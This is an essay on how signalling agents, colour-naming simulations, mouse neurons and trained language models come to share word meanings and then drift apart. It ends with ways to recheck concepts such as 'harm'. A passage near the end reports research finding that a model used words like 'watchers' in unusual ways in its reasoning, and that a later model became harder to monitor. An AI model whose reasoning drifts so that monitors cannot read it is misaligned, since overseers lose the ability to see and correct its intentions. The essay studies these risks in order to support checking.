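The two delivery robots had fixed networks for estimating harm. Most agents keep learning, so concepts that match today may stop matching when either agent changes. Simple signalling games show how agents can come to share a word's meaning, and why they may later stop sharing it without noticing.

### Two situations and two signals

David Lewis, who answered Putnam by appealing to natural groupings, had earlier devised a game in which signals begin with no meaning. He presented the game in *Convention* (1969), and *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* describes it as a reply to Quine's scepticism about meaning. Suppose Ana can see whether the tomatoes in a greenhouse are ripe. Ben can't see them but must decide whether to pick them or wait. Ana can communicate with him only by ringing a high bell or a low one. Both gain if Ben picks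 ripe tomatoes or leaves unripe ones, and otherwise neither does.

| Ana's bell for ripe and unripe | Ben's response to high and low | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High, low | Pick, wait | Always right |
| Low, high | Wait, pick | Always right |
| High, low | Wait, pick | Always wrong |
| Low, high | Pick, wait | Always wrong |

When ripe and unripe tomatoes are equally common, Ana and Ben succeed half the time if Ana always rings the same bell or Ben ignores the bells. Lewis called the two arrangements that always succeed signalling systems. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Signals* that swapping the bells in both agents' strategies doesn't change how well they do. This is a symmetry, like those of the hue circle, but it is harmless here because neither system is the correct one, and Ana and Ben only have to settle on the same one.

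Lewis assumed rational agents with common knowledge of the game, but Skyrms shows that agents can learn to match their signals by trial and error alone. Suppose Ana has an urn for each situation, containing a "high" ball and a "low" ball, and Ben has an urn for each bell, containing a "pick" ball and a "wait" ball. Ana draws from the urn for the situation she sees, and Ben draws from the urn for the bell he hears. They put the balls back and, after a success, each adds another ball of the type they drew.

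Suppose the tomatoes are ripe and, by chance, Ana rings the high bell and Ben picks. The next time the tomatoes are ripe, the chance of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 0.61. For unripe tomatoes it drops to 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.42, because Ben now tends to pick when he hears the high bell. But the low bell now works better than the high one for unripe tomatoes (1/2 against 1/3), so Ana will tend to collect "low" balls in her urn for unripe tomatoes, and both bells begin to acquire a meaning. Skyrms cites a proof that the process reaches a signalling system with probability one.

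The proof covers two equally likely situations. With more situations, agents can get stuck. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the urn game for a million rounds per run and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80%. About 10% of runs failed with three situations, 22% with four and 59% with eight. In the failed runs with three situations, the agents used two signals for one situation and the same signal for both of the others. They succeeded two-thirds of the time, and neither agent could do better by changing only its own behavior.

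With four situations, the share of successful runs rose from 78% to 99% when Barrett's agents removed a ball after each failure as well as adding one after each success. With eight situations, the same penalty made learning worse, and the agents did best when the penalty for a failure was half the reward for a success.

Agents had more trouble when some situations were rare. When one of three situations came up 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none of 100 runs produced a signalling system. In 63 of them the agents reached a success rate of 90%, so they still couldn't reliably tell two of the three situations apart. This is worrying for a word like "harm", whose most important cases may also be the rarest. People seem to have similar difficulties. *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) found that small groups of volunteers quickly gave signals a meaning in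 the simplest game, but were less likely to do so when there were more than two situations or when some situations were more common than others.

### Agreeing on colours by naming them

Ana and Ben already divide tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, asked what happens when agents must work out the categories as well as the words. They simulated populations of ten agents that learned about colour from 1,269 standard colour chips. The agents began with no colour categories, and played a guessing game in pairs:

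1. Both agents see the same four chips, and the speaker privately chooses one as the topic.
2. The speaker looks for a category that fits the topic but none of the other chips. If it has none, the game fails and the speaker adds or adjusts a category.
3. The speaker says its strongest word for that category, or invents one.
4. The hearer points to the chip that best fits its own category for the word. If it doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic and the hearer links the word to a category that picks it out.
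5. After a success, both agents strengthen the link between word and category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used, and the speaker shows the hearer the right chip.

Success also strengthens the category, so an agent tends to keep the categories that other agents understand. The population reached about 90% success. Steels and Belpaeme then measured the distance between the agents' sets of categories, where zero means identical, and compared it with the distance between agents that had learned to tell chips apart without talking.

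| How the agents learned | Distance within a population | Distance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Without naming | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| With naming | 0.30–0.55 | 3.8–6.1 |

Agents that learned alone could tell the chips apart almost perfectly, but they used different categories. Steels and Belpaeme report that these categories differ too much to support communication if the agents try to add words afterwards. When agents named the chips while learning, their categories became more similar. Agreement explains only part of this change, because the categories of populations that never met also became more similar. The better evidence for the effect of agreement is that, with naming, agents' categories were roughly ten times closer to those of their own population than to those of other populations.

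From the start, the agents all converted light into the same three numbers, so the simulation doesn't show that naming could align agents with different senses. Jameson objects in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that the model leaves out much of the variation among human observers. *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005) argues that the guessing game makes word learning too fast, and that children's slow progress with colour words fits better with learning from many situations.

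Agents also stayed in agreement when the population's members changed. Steels and Belpaeme regularly replaced one agent in a population of five with a newcomer that knew no words or categories. The newcomers learned the existing ones, and the agents continued to communicate successfully unless the replacements came too quickly.

Even so, two agents can use a word successfully for a long time while meaning different things by it. If the brightest object in view is usually also the only yellow one, one agent may take a word to mean "bright" and the other "yellow". They discover the difference only when they meet something like a bright blue object. Steels and Belpaeme compare this to Quine's rabbit example.

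### Coordination without a shared interpretation

Agents can also succeed in every possible round of a game and still interpret its signals in opposite ways. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Successful Misunderstandings*, a study of how a population gives meaning to signals by using them (emergent semantics). The agents take turns as sender and receiver. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver, in another room, hears the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both then learn whether they succeeded, but the sender never sees what the receiver did, and neither knows in advance which act goes with which light.

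Suppose the correct response to red is to open the switch. When Ana sends, she rings the high bell for red, and Ben opens the switch. When Ben sends, he rings the low bell for red, and Ana opens the switch. They never fail, but if Ana heard her own signal for red, the high bell, she would close the switch.

Across 1,000 simulations, pairs of agents reached perfect scores. Yet the sender would have done what the receiver did in only 49% of rounds, which is what we would expect if the agents settled on a separate convention for each direction of the conversation by chance. This mismatch became a problem when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, these populations earned only 80% of the maximum reward on average.

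Populations that began with three agents, all of whom interacted, avoided this almost entirely. At the end, the sender would have acted as the receiver did in 98% of rounds, and a fourth agent could join without lasting trouble. To see why, suppose Cleo joins Ana and Ben from the start, and everyone treats all partners alike. Ben and Cleo interpret signals the same way because both have to respond correctly to Ana's. Ana and Cleo also interpret signals the same way because both have to respond correctly to Ben's. All three therefore share one interpretation, and Ana would respond correctly to her own signals. The argument fails if Ana and Ben never talk to each other, and in simulations with that restriction, the match between sender and receiver fell back to 50%.

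As long as Ana and Ben never meet anyone else, it's fair to say they don't misunderstand each other, since each responds exactly as the other hopes. The set-up is extreme, because most speakers can see some of what their listeners do, as the agents in the guessing game could. Kondylidis and colleagues used very simple agents and left experiments with humans and language models to future work. Still, the result shows that a perfect record with one partner doesn't prove a shared interpretation. An AI system that works flawlessly with one user, or with a copy of itself, should also have to work with people it hasn't adapted to.

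### Codes that move within one brain

An agent's internal representations can change even when its words and the world stay the same. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded from the same neurons in mice over several weeks while presenting the same odours. The neurons' activity distinguished the odours on any given day, but a linear classifier trained on the first day's activity performed close to chance 32 days later.

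Relations among patterns of neural activity can be more stable than the responses of single neurons. Daniel Deitch, Alon Rubin and Yaniv Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, analysed recordings from six visual areas in mice that repeatedly watched the same films. Individual neurons changed their responses over minutes to days, but the relations among the population's activity patterns stayed stable. This supports the view that a representation can persist without a fixed code. It doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses those relations to keep perception steady, and the mice weren't applying concepts or words.

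The earlier example of three colours shows how often a reader must correct for drift in an agent's code. Suppose agent A's whole code turns by one degree a day, from red towards orange. The distances between A's colours never change, but red and orange are only about 37 degrees apart, so after 19 days a reader that still relied on the original codes would mistake red for orange. If it saw A's response to a ripe tomato once a week and corrected for the turn, its error would never exceed seven degrees. In general, the reader must check again before the code moves more than half the distance between neighbouring concepts.

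A reader that checked the code every day could do without the tomato as an anchor, because today's code for red would be much closer to yesterday's code for red than to yesterday's code for orange. After a long gap, it would need either an anchor or to match the codes again using the relations between colours. Experience may also slow the drift. Schoonover, Fink and colleagues found that responses to an odour drifted more slowly when mice smelled it daily, and sped up again when the daily exposure stopped.

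### Human words with new uses

Drift between agents is harder to detect, because the words can stay the same. Suppose two language models earn a reward whenever one of them gets the other to pick the right object. Just as Ana and Ben could swap their bells, both models could swap the meanings of "red" and "green" and earn exactly as much. Models trained on human text start with the human convention, but a reward for task success alone doesn't make them keep it.

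In 2017 Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues at Facebook reported in *Deal or No Deal?* that when they trained two negotiating programs together, the programs' language drifted away from English. They avoided the problem by training only one program and keeping the other fixed. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela had one program translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. When the reward depended only on the German translation, the English drifted. The best remedy combined a constraint that favoured fluent English with one that tied the English to pictures. Fluency alone can't preserve meaning, since "the red car" and "the green car" are equally fluent.

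These programs were small by today's standards, and later training methods usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original language, but the problem persists. In 2025, Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that OpenAI's o3 model used ordinary English words, such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "watchers", in unusual ways in its written reasoning. A reader who assumed the usual meanings could misjudge what the model was about to do.

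In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning. A change in what the model's words mean could cause this, but so could leaving out steps or writing less, even if the model used every word as people do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check what the words in the reasoning predict about the model's behaviour, as well as how much the reasoning reveals.

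### When an agent replaces its model of the world

An agent may also discover that the things its goal refers to don't exist in the way it had assumed. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, it can't tell which states of the new model satisfy the goal. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology, its model of what the world contains, has changed.

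One way out would be to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since those reports don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the room and not about the thermometer, which the agent might learn to manipulate. He proposes instead to translate the new states into old ones and let them inherit the old values. If U(o) is the value of an old state o, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to o, the new value is

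U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where the sum runs over all the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a reverse translation ψ from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Let T₀ and T₁ describe what an action does in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ describe what the sensors report in each state. Then, for every action, the translations should satisfy as nearly as possible

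ψT₀φ ≈ T₁ and A₀φ ≈ A₁,

and the same in the other direction. In words, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran the search for the best translation ten times because it often stopped at a local optimum. The search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell about equally between the old second and third. Only the fifth cell therefore inherits the value of the old right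 end, as most people would expect.

The translation is not exact, and no translation could be, because a four-cell corridor has too few cells to reproduce one with five. A step right from the second cell should lead to the third, but the prediction made through the old model gives the third cell a probability of 28% and the fourth 72%.

The method matches states by their relations, not by the names of the cells. But both models use the same actions and sensor readings, which serve as anchors. Without them, the agent could match the corridor to its mirror image, which would fit just as well, and might then go to the left end instead of the right.

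The example also requires a choice between "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end", which described the same cell in the old model but describe different cells in the new one. De Blanc finds the right end more natural but admits that the fourth cell is barely plausible. The sensor for the right end supports the first reading, but it can't show which one the programmer intended. De Blanc also calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and movements.

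### Returning to shared situations

The obvious remedy in all these cases is for agents to return to situations they share, use the word, and correct each other, as parents and children do. After either agent changes, the two may need to recheck the anchors they first used to match their concepts, however many there were.

Repeating the easy cases helps little, however, because different rules can agree on them, as the different rules for "red" all do on ripe tomatoes. To check whether a system still applies "harm" as they do, people should look for cases where its new knowledge might have separated two things that used to go together. They should test rare cases more often than they occur naturally, because ordinary use may give the agents almost no practice with them. They should also bring in people who haven't worked with the system before.

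Some situations can't serve as checks. Nobody can stage a disaster to see whether an AI system would call it one, and a description of a disaster tests the system's response to words, which may differ from its response to the event. A system may also develop concepts for things that people can't perceive or don't understand. People can then correct the system only on consequences that both can observe, such as whether a patient recovers.

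Checks also don't settle whose use of a word should count as correct. In the guessing game both agents adjust, so a population can keep agreeing while its use of words changes greatly. The same could happen to people who talk to AI systems every day. If a system gradually comes to call fewer things "private" and its users follow, the system and its users will pass every check of whether they agree, although users ten years earlier would have objected. Someone would have to keep a record of how people used the word before to detect the change, and then decide which changes were improvements.
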